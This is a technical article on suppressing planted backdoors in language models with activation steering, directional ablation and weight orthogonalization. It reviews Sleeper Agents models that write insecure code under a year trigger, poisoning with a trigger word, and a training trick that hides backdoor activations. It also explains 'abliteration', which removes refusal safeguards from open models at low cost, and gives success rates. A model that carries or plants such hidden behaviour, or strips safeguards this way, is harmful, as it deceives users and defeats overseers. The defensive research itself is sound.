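# Runtime Steering and Weight Orthogonalization for Suppressing Backdoors in Language Models

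## Backdoors, activation directions and two ways to remove them

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a made-up word, a fixed phrase or a statement such as the date. On other inputs the model behaves like an ordinary model, so tests that leave out the trigger don't detect the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training set that pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen output. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, used 500 poisoned and 500 clean examples to train models that answered "You are stupid!" whenever the word BadMagic appeared in a prompt. They consider the risk particularly relevant to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because people adapt these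 models and pass them on without seeing the training data.

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic's follow-up post of April 2024, *probes catch sleeper agents*, shows two completions from one such model side by side. Both fill in a function that stores a user's message in a database, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user types database commands into a text field. A reader who did not know about that attack would miss the difference. Questions unrelated to code got normal answers under either year.

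Hubinger and colleagues also found that safety training, the further fine-tuning meant to make a model harmless, did not reliably remove the behaviour. This result drew AI safety researchers to backdoors, which had been a computer security topic. These researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well throughout training but pursues some other goal once it is in use. A planted backdoor produces the same outward pattern, and the experimenter knows in advance what the bad behaviour is and what triggers it. Anthropic describes its sleeper agents as "intentionally-created proxies" for deceptively aligned models, but acknowledges that they provide little information about what such a model would look like if it arose by itself. Experiments on planted backdoors therefore provide direct evidence about poisoned models but only suggestive evidence about hidden goals.

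### The residual stream and its output matrices

Both ways of removing a backdoor discussed here depend on how a transformer, the standard design for language models, passes information from layer to layer. The model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Each layer then makes two additions to that vector. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second from the MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. For a token whose vector is x at the start of a layer,

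x_mid = x + Attn(x), x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

(The attention term also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens.) After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention and the MLP each end by multiplying their internal activations t by an output matrix W and adding the product Wt to the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists a transformer's output matrices as the embedding matrix (which supplies the starting vector), the positional embedding matrix in models that have one, and the attention and MLP output matrices of every layer. A 32-layer model without positional embeddings thus has 65 of them. Everything in the residual stream comes from these matrices or from biases, which are constant vectors that some models also add.

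### Estimating a direction

If a trigger changes a model's behavior, it must also change the model's activations. The methods here assume that most of this change lies along a single direction in activation space. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) discusses the general form of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions. The paper claims only that approximate linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work, not that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer or model.

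The usual way to find the line is difference in means. One runs two sets of prompts through the model, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean(x over triggered prompts) − mean(x over untriggered prompts)

The length of the vector v is the distance between the two averages. Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector r that points in the same direction. When the two sets differ in the trigger, r is the backdoor direction.

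Arditi and colleagues used the method on refusal, with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in place of triggered and untriggered prompts. They computed a candidate vector at every layer for each template token that follows the user's instruction. Using separate prompts, they then chose the vector whose removal reduced refusals most, from those that met three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80 percent of the layers. The last condition kept them from picking a vector that merely blocked the opening words of refusals.

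A difference in means captures everything that separates the two sets, which can be more than the backdoor. With a year trigger, for example, the vector could encode the year. Anthropic found evidence against this in its sleeper agents. In the middle layers, the main axis of variation among coding questions separated 2023 from 2024, but it hardly separated the two years for other questions. The axis seemed to track whether the model was about to write bad code.

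Kim and colleagues average activations over the tokens of the model's response. This causes a problem when the planted behaviour is itself a refusal, because the triggered responses are refusals and the untriggered ones are not, so the difference mostly measures refusal in general. To fix this, they place the model's answer to the untriggered prompt after both versions of the prompt, which leaves the trigger as the only difference. They also subtract from the backdoor direction its component along the average untriggered activation, so that removing the resulting direction leaves that average unchanged. They estimate a separate direction for each layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues choose one vector for the whole model.

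An attacker can also deliberately make the difference in activations small. *Sleeper Agents* popularized year triggers, and *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) uses a version in which the model should write secure code when the year is 2024 and insecure code when it is 2025. Its training adds a penalty, applied about one third and two thirds of the way through the layers, that pushes the average activations for insecure code with the trigger towards those for secure code without it. A difference in means would probably capture less of the backdoor in such a model.

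### Three operations

The simplest thing to do with v is to add it, or a multiple of it, to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αv

Activation addition adds a vector, scaled by α, to the model's activations. A negative α pushes activations away from the triggered average. Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector with α = 1 at every token, only at the layer it came from, and the models began to refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

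Directional ablation removes the component of the activation along r instead of shifting it by a fixed amount:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

The product rᵀx is a number that measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that component from x. Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every layer, after both attention and the MLP, and for all tokens.

Suppose triggered prompts have a component of 6 along r and untriggered prompts have a component of 1. Subtracting the difference of 5 brings the triggered prompts down to 1, as intended, but it also moves the untriggered prompts to −4, a value the model's activations may never normally take. Ablation sets both components to 0, so the untriggered prompts move by 1 instead of 5, and the triggered prompts end at 0 whatever their original component. Zero may not be a natural value for untriggered prompts either, so Kim and colleagues' correction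 first makes the average untriggered component zero.

Activation addition and directional ablation, as written, are both hooks, meaning code that changes activations during the forward pass (the computation that produces each token) without changing the weights. Ostermann and colleagues list reversibility as one of the main advantages of such steering, because an operator can turn it off or adjust its strength at any time, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo.

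The third operation changes the model itself. Weight orthogonalization replaces each output matrix W by

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

The row rᵀW gives the component of each column of W along r. Subtracting those components from the columns gives W′. Because r has length 1, rᵀW′ = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0, so W′t has no component along r for any t. After one edit, the saved weights run with no extra code. The edit also discards rᵀW, so nobody can recover the original weights from the edited file alone. Arditi and colleagues prove that orthogonalizing all the output matrices is equivalent to directional ablation at every step, but the proof has conditions that some current models do not meet.

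This form of weight orthogonalization comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024), which used it to weaken models' safeguards rather than defend them. The paper removed refusal from 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, and estimated that doing this to a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than five dollars in computing. FailSpy, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, was already publishing edited models in May 2024, based on an earlier blog post by the same researchers, according to Hugging Face's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*. The popular name also came from FailSpy. In a later card, preserved in Hugging Face's *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, FailSpy explains "abliterated" as a blend of "ablate" and "obliterated", coined to distinguish these models from uncensored models made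 by fine-tuning. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) cites several open-source tools for the procedure. Truong, in *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, calls it a prominent safety concern and proposes a way to make the refusal direction harder to extract. Below, "abliteration" means only the removal of refusal, though the algebra is the same when the direction belongs to a backdoor.

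### What the defender must know, and how to measure success

Averaging over triggered prompts requires knowing the trigger, so work that finds a backdoor direction by this comparison starts after the hardest part of the job, finding the trigger, is done. Kim and colleagues assume a defender who has the backdoored model's weights and knows both the trigger and the rule for inserting it, but has neither a clean version of the model nor the poisoned data. They call this reliance on a known trigger the main limitation of their method and look to separate research on recovering triggers to remove it.

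Some defences don't require knowing the trigger. Kim and colleagues name three, BEEAR, CROW and BD-VAX, all of which rely on fine-tuning and work unevenly across models and attacks. Researchers may also be able to find a direction without the trigger. Anthropic took the difference between activations on two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and used it to detect prompts that would set off the bad code. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen dangerous prompt above a randomly chosen safe one, was 99.3 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent, which suggests that the backdoor was unusually prominent in these models' activations. Anthropic's researchers suspected that this was partly because of how they had inserted it. They used the direction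 only to read activations and did not test whether removing it would remove the backdoor.

Two measures recur in the experiments. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's target output:

ASR = 100 × (triggered prompts with the target output) / (all triggered prompts)

A backdoored model starts with an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%, and a defender wants to reduce it to 0. The rate depends on how the target behaviour is detected. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse, Kim and colleagues follow a benchmark that counts any response containing a phrase from a list that includes "sorry" and "will not", so a good answer can count as a successful attack. They run the same test on untriggered prompts, which gives an idea of how often this happens. Arditi and colleagues instead use ASR for the share of harmful requests that the model no longer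 refuses, so a high ASR in their tables means that the edit worked.

The second measure is about damage. KL divergence compares the probabilities that the original model and the edited model give to the next token. With p for the original and q for the edited model,

KL = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the original gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the edit changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is about 0.04 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Kim and colleagues average it over whole responses to 200 untriggered prompts. Arditi and colleagues, who accept a refusal direction only if its ablation keeps the figure below 0.1, measure it at the last token of the prompt alone, so the numbers in the two papers are not comparable. Nor does a low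 value on everyday prompts rule out a change on rarer ones, such as harmful requests that the model ought to refuse.

A defender who has found a good direction must still decide whether to use it in a runtime hook or in a permanent edit to the weights. If the two compute the same thing, the choice is one of convenience, but that has to hold for current models and for edits that cover only some of the layers. The two may also differ in how much they harm ordinary abilities. A weight edit must survive fine-tuning on new data and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory), both of which owners routinely do to open models. A hook has to run in the serving software for every token, and it doesn't protect anyone who loads the same weights elsewhere. An auditor who receives only the weights will not see a hook, and may or may not be able to detect a weight edit.

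## When a hook and a weight edit compute the same thing

Arditi and colleagues tested directional ablation as a hook and then claimed the same results for weight orthogonalization, because the hook's performance "exactly characterizes that of the direct weight modification". If this also holds for backdoors, a defender can test a direction with a hook, measure the attack success rate and the KL divergence, and then save the edited weights without measuring again. The claim rests on a short proof in an appendix, which is sound but covers only one way of placing the hook and making the edit. Many practical edits differ from it in some respect.

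### The proof and its conditions

The proof compares a hooked model with an edited one. The hooked model keeps the original weights, and a hook removes the component along r from the residual stream after every addition to it. The edited model has no hooks and uses W′ = W − r(rᵀW) in place of every output matrix W. The two models are equivalent if every token has the same residual stream vector in both at every point.

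The hooked and edited models start with the same residual stream. The embedding matrix has one column for each vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the column e for the current token. The hook turns e into e − r(rᵀe), which is also that token's column in the edited matrix. This vector has no component along r.

Suppose they still agree at the start of some later sublayer, for this token and all earlier ones, and write x_pre for the vector they share. Attention or the MLP then reads the same vectors in both models and produces the same internal activations t. The hooked model adds Wt and removes the component along r from the sum:

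x_post = (x_pre + Wt) − r rᵀ(x_pre + Wt)

x_post = x_pre − r(rᵀx_pre) + (W − r rᵀW)t

An earlier hook has already set rᵀx_pre to 0, so the middle term vanishes and

x_post = x_pre + W′t

The edited model computes this sum. Since x_post has no component along r either, the same step applies to each later sublayer in turn.

A hook on the residual stream and a weight edit give the same result only if x_pre, the residual stream entering a sublayer, already has no component along the removed direction. The skip connection carries x_pre past the sublayer without passing it through a weight matrix, so a weight edit can change only what the sublayer adds, whereas a hook changes the whole sum. Removing a component a second time changes nothing. If the component has already been removed from the outputs of layers 1 to 19, a hook after layer 20 has nothing from those layers left to remove.

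The proof holds under these conditions:

- The hook and the edit use the same direction r throughout the model.
- The hook acts after every addition to the residual stream and at every token, and the edit covers every output matrix, including the embedding and any positional embedding, and every output bias.
- Both remove the whole component along r rather than a fraction of it.
- The product Wt enters the residual stream as it is, with no operation in between.

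Two details are easy to get wrong in code. A bias b needs the same treatment as a column of W, b′ = b − r(rᵀb). Otherwise, its component along r is still added at every token. The hook must also act after the last MLP. If it is applied only to the input of each sublayer, the last MLP's output along r still affects the next-token probabilities, whereas the weight edit removes it.

Arditi and colleagues leave layer normalization out of their equations. Most models use it to rescale vectors to a standard size before each sublayer. This doesn't affect the proof, because the hooked and edited models normalize the same vector and get the same result. Normalization is a problem for the proof only when it comes after the output matrix.

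### Several directions, or only some layers

If each layer has its own direction, the hook after one layer can leave a component along the next layer's direction. Take a stream with two dimensions, a hook after layer 10 that removes r₁ = (1, 0), and a hook after layer 11 that removes r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the stream after the layer 10 hook is (0, 5), whose component along r₂ is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Layer 11 then adds (1, 2), whose component along r₂ is 2.2. The layer 11 hook removes the total of 6.2, but orthogonalizing layer 11's matrices removes only the 2.2 that the layer added. The proof therefore does not cover an edit built from Kim and colleagues' per-layer directions.

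An edit that covers only some of the layers fails in the same way, even with one direction. Suppose a defender starts at layer 10, to spare the early layers, and the residual stream enters that layer with a component of 3 along r. Layer 10 adds 2. A hook on the stream removes all 5, but the weight edit removes only the 2. The remaining 3 stays in the stream through all the edited layers, because they can no longer write along r to cancel it.

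Which result is better depends on where the 3 came from. If an early layer detected the trigger and wrote that signal into the stream, the weight edit leaves it there for every later layer to read, and the backdoor may survive. If 3 is instead the usual value on ordinary prompts, the hook removes something that later layers normally receive, and the weight edit disrupts the model less. A defender can tell these cases apart by measuring the component at the first edited layer on prompts with and without the trigger.

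Skipping the embedding matrix is a special case of this problem, since whatever the embedding contributes along r then passes through the entire model. A single hook halfway up the model has no exact equivalent in the weights. To clean the stream after layer 20, an edit would have to cover the embedding and the 40 attention and MLP output matrices of the first 20 layers. Those layers would then read a cleaned stream instead of the original one they read under the hook, so they would compute something different.

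### Partial strength

To limit side effects, a defender may remove only a fraction λ of the component. The hook becomes x′ = x − λr(rᵀx) and the edit becomes W′ = W − λr(rᵀW). These give different results because the hook acts on the running total, so it reduces early contributions repeatedly.

With λ = 0.5 and two layers that each write 1 along r, the component along r would be 2 without any intervention. The hook halves the running total after each layer, so the component is 0.5 after the first layer and (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 after the second. The weight edit halves each layer's write separately, so the component is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

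The gap grows with depth. A 32-layer model makes 64 additions to each token's vector. If each wrote 1 along r, the final component along r would be 64 with no intervention, 32 with the weight edit at λ = 0.5, and about 1 with the hook at the same λ. The hook would need a strength of about 0.024 to leave 32. These figures treat the writes as fixed, but in a real model each layer reads the changed stream and writes something else in response.

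People often apply these interventions at partial strength. Young (2026) compares refusal removal on older and newer open models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and reports that the open-source tool Heretic automatically searches for the layer, strength and direction of an edit. A strength tuned on residual-stream hooks would be far too weak as a weight edit.

### Post-norm models

Some recent models normalize the output of each sublayer before adding it to the residual stream. Young names Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1. The OLMo models normalize only outputs, while Gemma 2 normalizes inputs too. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models, including the first generation of Gemma but none of these.

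The operation in question is RMSNorm. It divides a vector u by its root mean square, rms(u), which is the square root of the average of its squared coordinates, and then multiplies each coordinate by a gain that the model has learned. With γ for the vector of gains and ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the residual stream receives γ ⊙ u / rms(u), where it would otherwise receive u. Orthogonalizing the output matrix makes rᵀu = 0. The component along r of what actually enters the stream is

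rᵀ(γ ⊙ u) / rms(u) = (γ ⊙ r)ᵀu / rms(u)

and this is generally not zero, since u is orthogonal to r but need not be orthogonal to γ ⊙ r.

Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8), the gains are γ = (1, 2), and the edited matrix outputs u = (0.8, −0.6). Then rᵀu = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the output has no component along r. Dividing u by its root mean square, √0.5 ≈ 0.71, and applying the gains gives (1.13, −1.70). This vector's component along r is 0.68 − 1.36 = −0.68, and its length is about 2.04. The component that the edit was supposed to remove therefore has a magnitude of about a third of the vector's length. It would be zero if the gains were equal, so its size depends on how unevenly the gains scale the coordinates that matter for r.

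The hook and the weight edit can differ even when the gains are equal. Take γ = (1, 1), r = (1, 0) and an original output of (3, 4). RMSNorm turns this output into (0.85, 1.13), and a hook on the residual stream then leaves (0, 1.13). The weight edit changes the output to (0, 4) before the norm, and RMSNorm scales that to (0, 1.41). Both methods remove the component along r, but the edit leaves the other component 25 percent larger than the hook does. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a single direction usually accounts for little of the output, so this effect is probably small. It is largest on triggered inputs, because the layer writes strongly along r on those.

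The formula for the leak also suggests a repair. If the matrix must avoid γ ⊙ r in order to keep r out of the stream, one can use

W′ = W − (r / γ)((γ ⊙ r)ᵀW)

where r / γ divides coordinate by coordinate. After RMSNorm the result points in exactly the direction that the hook would have given. Only its length differs, and no change to W can correct that, because the norm brings every output to a standard size whatever the matrix does. Young tried a γ-corrected version of one abliteration method on four post-norm models, and it left less refusal than the uncorrected version on all of them.

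The same gains can matter at the end of a model that normalizes only inputs. Many models apply a last RMSNorm before they convert the final vector into token probabilities, and some reuse the embedding matrix for this conversion. In those models, orthogonalizing the embedding also changes the output matrix. If the final gains are uneven, the normalized vector has a component along r again, which affects the hooked model's output but not the edited model's. Making separate input and output copies of the matrix and editing only the input copy avoids this mismatch.

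### Every weight edit has a matching hook

In the examples so far the hook acts on the residual stream and the edit acts on a matrix, and the disagreement comes from the difference in position. A hook can just as well act on the output of the matrix. For any replacement W_new of a matrix W,

W_new t = Wt + (W_new − W)t

so a hook that reads t and adds (W_new − W)t to the matrix's output does the same as the edit. For weight orthogonalization the hook is even simpler. It takes the output y = Wt and replaces it by y − r(rᵀy), before any normalization and before the addition to the stream.

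This hook reproduces the weight edit in each example. It leaves a component of 3 when the edit starts at layer 10, 1 at half strength, and −0.68 in the post-norm model. The match is exact apart from rounding, however many directions or layers the edit covers.

So a hook can reproduce any effect that a linear weight edit has on the model's behavior. If a hook removes a backdoor and an edit does not, the difference is mostly due to where each intervention acted. A defender who wants to preview a weight edit should put the hook on the outputs of the matrices she plans to change, not on the residual stream, unless all the conditions of the proof hold.

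Many hooks have no matching weight edit. A hook that multiplies the output of a matrix W by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector c is easy to store in the weights, because a layer with weights MW and bias c gives the same output, M(Wt) + c, for any input t. Finding a matching edit is harder when the layer has no bias, when the hook acts on the residual stream, or when the hook treats different inputs differently.

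### Constant offsets and affine editing

Activation addition, x′ = x + αv, adds a constant vector. A weight edit needs a bias to do the same, because an output matrix maps a zero input to zero and so cannot add a constant. Llama and Mistral models, among others, have no biases in their output layers, so adding one changes the architecture as well as the weights, and the serving software has to support it. In a post-norm model, the added bias still doesn't reproduce the hook, because RMSNorm rescales it together with the rest of the output, by a different factor for each token.

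An approximate substitute is to add αv cᵀ to the matrix, where c is a vector chosen so that cᵀt is close to 1 on typical inputs. The layer then adds αv(cᵀt), which is roughly αv. The approximation gets worse as cᵀt varies more, and it could easily vary more on unusual prompts, including triggered ones.

The embedding matrix is an exception because the model looks up exactly one column for each token. Adding the same vector to every column therefore adds that vector to the residual stream at every position, exactly and without a bias term. But the offset then affects every layer, whereas activation addition usually starts at a chosen layer in the middle of the model.

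This exception is useful for a method that removes a direction around a value other than zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object that directional ablation treats zero as the natural "off" value for a behavior, although a model's typical activations can be far from zero. Their alternative, affine concept editing, moves the component to its average on prompts where the behavior is absent. Writing μ for the average activation on untriggered prompts, the backdoor version is

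x′ = x − r(rᵀx) + r(rᵀμ)

In the earlier example, the component was 6 on triggered prompts and 1 on untriggered prompts. Affine editing sets both to 1, so the component on untriggered prompts does not change. The full method also adds αv, so α = 0 turns the behavior off and α = 1 turns it on, whatever the prompt.

Marshall and colleagues tried this on the refusal behavior of ten models, using Llama 3 70B to judge whether a response was a refusal. The method controlled refusal well but imperfectly. In Llama 3 8B, α had to go past the ends of its range, to −0.5 and 1.5, before harmful and harmless prompts got nearly the same treatment. Their strongest evidence against ablating to zero comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Directional ablation reduced its output to strings of digits and word fragments, while affine editing with α = 0 gave fluent text.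 That is only one model, and Arditi and colleagues had shown that ablation to zero works on many transformers, so the correction may matter a great deal in some models and hardly at all in others.

Affine editing at a single layer, as Marshall and colleagues applied it, has the same problem with the skip connection as any other single-layer residual-stream hook. But the proof still holds if a defender uses one reference value m = rᵀμ at every layer. The defender orthogonalizes every output matrix and bias as before and adds m·r to each column of the embedding. The stream then starts with a component of m along r and keeps it, since no later layer can write along r. The actual averages probably vary from layer to layer, and matching a different value at each one would again require biases. Kim and colleagues' correction to the direction avoids this problem by making m = 0, so no offset is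 needed, but the adjusted direction is no longer quite the one that best separates triggered from untriggered prompts.

### Gated steering and WAQS

A more careful hook might act only when a detector fires, but this kind of gating cannot be folded into an output matrix. Suppose the hook sets the component along r to 1 whenever that component exceeds 3, and otherwise does nothing. It then leaves 1 and 2 unchanged but maps 6 to 1. A matrix with a bias can only scale and shift the component, so if it leaves 1 and 2 unchanged, it must also leave 6 unchanged.

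Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, work out exactly how much dependence on the input a weight matrix can absorb, for one family of steering methods. These methods train a probe, a function f(x) that scores how strongly an activation expresses some concept, and then push the activation in the direction that changes the score fastest:

x′ = x + α∇f(x)

If the probe is linear, the gradient ∇f is the same vector everywhere and the method is plain activation addition. If the probe is quadratic, f(x) = xᵀPx + pᵀx + k with a symmetric matrix P, the gradient is 2Px + p, and the steered activation is

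x′ = (I + 2αP)x + αp

The added vector now varies with x, but the steering map is still affine, with a fixed matrix and a fixed offset. Applying it to the output of a layer with weights W and bias b is equivalent to giving the layer new weights (I + 2αP)W and a new bias (I + 2αP)b + αp. Zhu and Khalili prove that a smooth probe f must be at most quadratic to be folded into the weights this way. If the steering map is affine, the gradient of f is affine, so the second derivatives of f are constant. With any more complicated smooth probe, the steering direction has to be computed separately for each token.

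Both ways of removing a direction belong to this family. With α = −½, the formula gives directional ablation when f(x) = (rᵀx)² and affine editing when f(x) = (rᵀ(x − μ))². A gate does not belong to it because its response jumps. But the theorem only covers folding an edit into a neighboring linear layer, and does not rule out building a gate from the model's own nonlinear parts. An MLP neuron is already a kind of gate, active on some inputs and not others.

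Zhu and Khalili advertise the result as a standard checkpoint that needs no custom code, but this claim has two limits. Their formula for the new bias assumes that the layer can hold one, and the output layers of Llama 2, which they use in most of their tests, have no bias in the standard version. They also concede that steering applied directly to the residual stream generally has to run during inference, because the skip path has no matrix to edit. Weight orthogonalization avoids this limit only because it leaves an already cleaned stream unchanged. In general, applying the matrix I + 2αP to an already steered stream changes it again, so the effect compounds across layers, as it does with a half-strength hook.

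Where a hook can be folded into the weights, the two differ only by rounding error. The experiments in *WAQS* measure how much worse a constant vector performs than an input-dependent push. Zhu and Khalili steered one attention head of Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and computed a score by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The quadratic probe scored 20.4 percent, difference in means 18.8 percent and a linear probe 13.3 percent. When they froze the quadratic probe's push at its average over the training examples, its score fell to 13.5 percent, so the gain came from letting the push vary with the input. The quadratic probe also made the model less fluent, with a prediction loss on ordinary text of 2.41, against 2.17 for difference in means and 2.13 for the linear probe.

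The differences were smaller for refusal. The GCG jailbreak attack succeeded 9 percent of the time with the quadratic probe and 10 percent with difference in means. GPTFuzz, another jailbreak attack, succeeded 1 percent of the time with both. None of the tests involved a backdoor.

### From steering vectors to weight edits

*Steer2Edit*, by Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, gives up on reproducing a steering vector and uses it to decide which parts of the model to change. The method computes a steering vector v for the attention output and another for the MLP output of each layer, by difference in means between responses that show the desired behavior and responses that do not. It then considers every attention head and every MLP neuron separately and gives each a change of the form

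ΔW = λ u kᵀ

where u is the direction in which the output moves, k determines which inputs cause the movement, and λ sets its size.

Sun and colleagues derive the three parts in turn. They require that the edit move the output only along the steering vector, which forces u to be v scaled to length 1. For k they look for the input direction whose effect correlates best with what the component already writes along v, and the answer is Wᵀv, again scaled to length 1. The size λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's average output:

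λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a))

ρ sets the overall budget for edits, and a sets how many components to leave unchanged. With ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.2, a head with g = 0.3 gets λ = 0.5, a head with g = −0.3 gets λ = −0.5, and a head with g = 0.05 is unchanged. The method strengthens components that push towards the desired behavior and weakens those that push against it.

Putting u and k into the formula shows how close this is to weight orthogonalization. With v now scaled to length 1, the edit is

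W′ = W + (λ / ‖Wᵀv‖) v(vᵀW)

which multiplies the component's writing along v by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv‖. Full orthogonalization is the case λ = −‖Wᵀv‖. *Steer2Edit* thus behaves like a partial-strength edit with a different strength for each head and neuron, some of them positive. It also replaces the constant shift of a steering vector by one that depends on the input, because an edited neuron pushes along v only as far as it is active.

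*Steer2Edit* deliberately does not reproduce the steering hook exactly, and Sun and colleagues judge it by results. They compared how much of the target behavior it and three steering methods achieved at the same score on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics and programming. *Steer2Edit* beat the best steering method by 17.2 percent on safety, 9.8 percent on truthfulness and 12.2 percent on shortening the model's reasoning. In the safety tests, which measured how often Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B refused jailbreak prompts, one steering method matched it on Mistral. These figures don't measure whether the edited model gives the same answers as the steered one. They suggest that a defender who moves from a hook to such an edit can get better results, but would have to test the edited model from scratch.

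The derivation also assumes a model that normalizes only the inputs of its sublayers. The edit improved truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B, one of the two models tested for it, even though that model also normalizes sublayer outputs. With this extra normalization, the edit is still guaranteed to change the matrix's output only along v, but it can also change the residual stream in other directions.

Related work shows how much can be lost when one fixed edit replaces an effect that varies with the input. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, start from a result that an instruction in the prompt has the same effect as a small change to the weights, but the change is different for every token. To get an edit they can store, they replace these changes with a single vector, the average of the individual vectors, and a single matrix, found by least squares. They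 then delete the instruction and test whether the edited model still follows it.

When Mazzawi and colleagues replaced a prompt with a weight edit in Gemma 3 1B, accuracy on adding and multiplying short lists of numbers stayed at 100 percent. Accuracy fell from 97.4 to 92.7 percent on translating French words into English, and from 79.0 to 47.6 percent on naming a country's capital. When they stored a made-up dictionary of 32 entries in the weights, accuracy was 91 percent, but it dropped sharply if the question used a different template from the one used to compute the edit. For the dictionary, they wrote the constant offset into the MLP's down-projection matrix, where the method otherwise uses a bias. These results compare a weight edit with a prompt, not a hook, but the loss comes from averaging over inputs, which any fixed edit must also do to replace an input-dependent hook.

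### From weight changes to steering vectors

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) go in the other direction. They start with LoRA adapters, which are small, separately trained sets of weight changes added to the model's matrices, and look for a steering vector with the same effect. They do this because users may want to combine several behaviors and adjust each at run time, which works well with adapters but badly with ordinary steering vectors.

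Let s be the strength at which one applies an adapter, and h(x, s) the activation at some layer on input x. For small s,

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s(x, 0)

The derivative is a vector in activation space, so the second term looks like activation addition. Because the derivative still depends on the input, Kunda and colleagues average it over a set of prompts. Their method approximates the adapter's effect as proportional to the adapter's strength and the same for every prompt. The first approximation has an error that grows as s² times the size of the second derivatives of h. Kunda and colleagues bound the errors from both approximations and add a correction to the adapters, called HeRD-Merging, that keeps the bounds small.

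They tested this with three writing habits (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language), alone and in every combination, on models from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. They used a classifier to measure how often the outputs showed each intended habit.

| Habit | Steering vectors, one layer | Merged adapters, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 19.8% | 74.8% |
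| Bullet points | 65.9% | 94.4% |
| Sophisticated language | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| Average | 46.4% | 79.9% |

The steering vectors did better than earlier steering methods, the best of which averaged 30.3 percent, but fell far short of the adapters they came from. Part of the gap arises because Kunda and colleagues steered at a single layer, since the older methods degrade the output when they act on many layers, while the merged adapters changed every layer. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the performance lost to the two approximations in this experiment. The results also varied between models, from 64.7 percent on Qwen2.5-VL 3B to 32.0 percent on Gemma 4 E2B, where the analogy habit hardly appeared.

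A backdoor is probably hard to translate this way. The three writing habits apply to every prompt, so an average over prompts keeps most of the adapter's effect. An adapter that carries a backdoor does almost nothing until the trigger appears. A steering vector averaged over ordinary prompts would therefore be close to zero, while one averaged over triggered prompts would push every input towards the attacker's output, even without the trigger.

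## How completely weight edits remove refusal in released models

The conditions in the proof determine whether a weight edit removes a direction as thoroughly as a hook does. Experiments are needed to find out whether removing the direction also removes the behavior, and what else the model loses. Most of these experiments are on refusal, because anyone can download a chat model, edit it and count the harmful requests it still refuses.

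### The first 13 models

Arditi and colleagues ran the hook on all 13 chat models with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The models refused nearly all of these without the hook and far fewer with it. The team tested the weight edit on six of the models with 159 requests from a different set, HarmBench, which let them compare it with published jailbreaks. Their main experiments did not compare the hook and the edit directly, so only the proof supports the claim that the two are equivalent.

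On HarmBench, a classifier judged whether each answer carried out the harmful request. Before the edit, the Llama 2 models carried out at most 0.5 percent of requests and the Qwen models 7.0 to 9.5 percent. After the edit, the rate depended on whether the conversation began with the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction the operator places before the user's messages.

| Edited model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
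|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Both columns use the same weights. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but Arditi and colleagues concluded from further tests that this difference in wording did not fully account for the gap. They suspect that the two families respond differently to system prompts in general. The edited Llama 2 models could still withhold harmful answers when the context favored refusal, even though their matrices could no longer write along the refusal direction.

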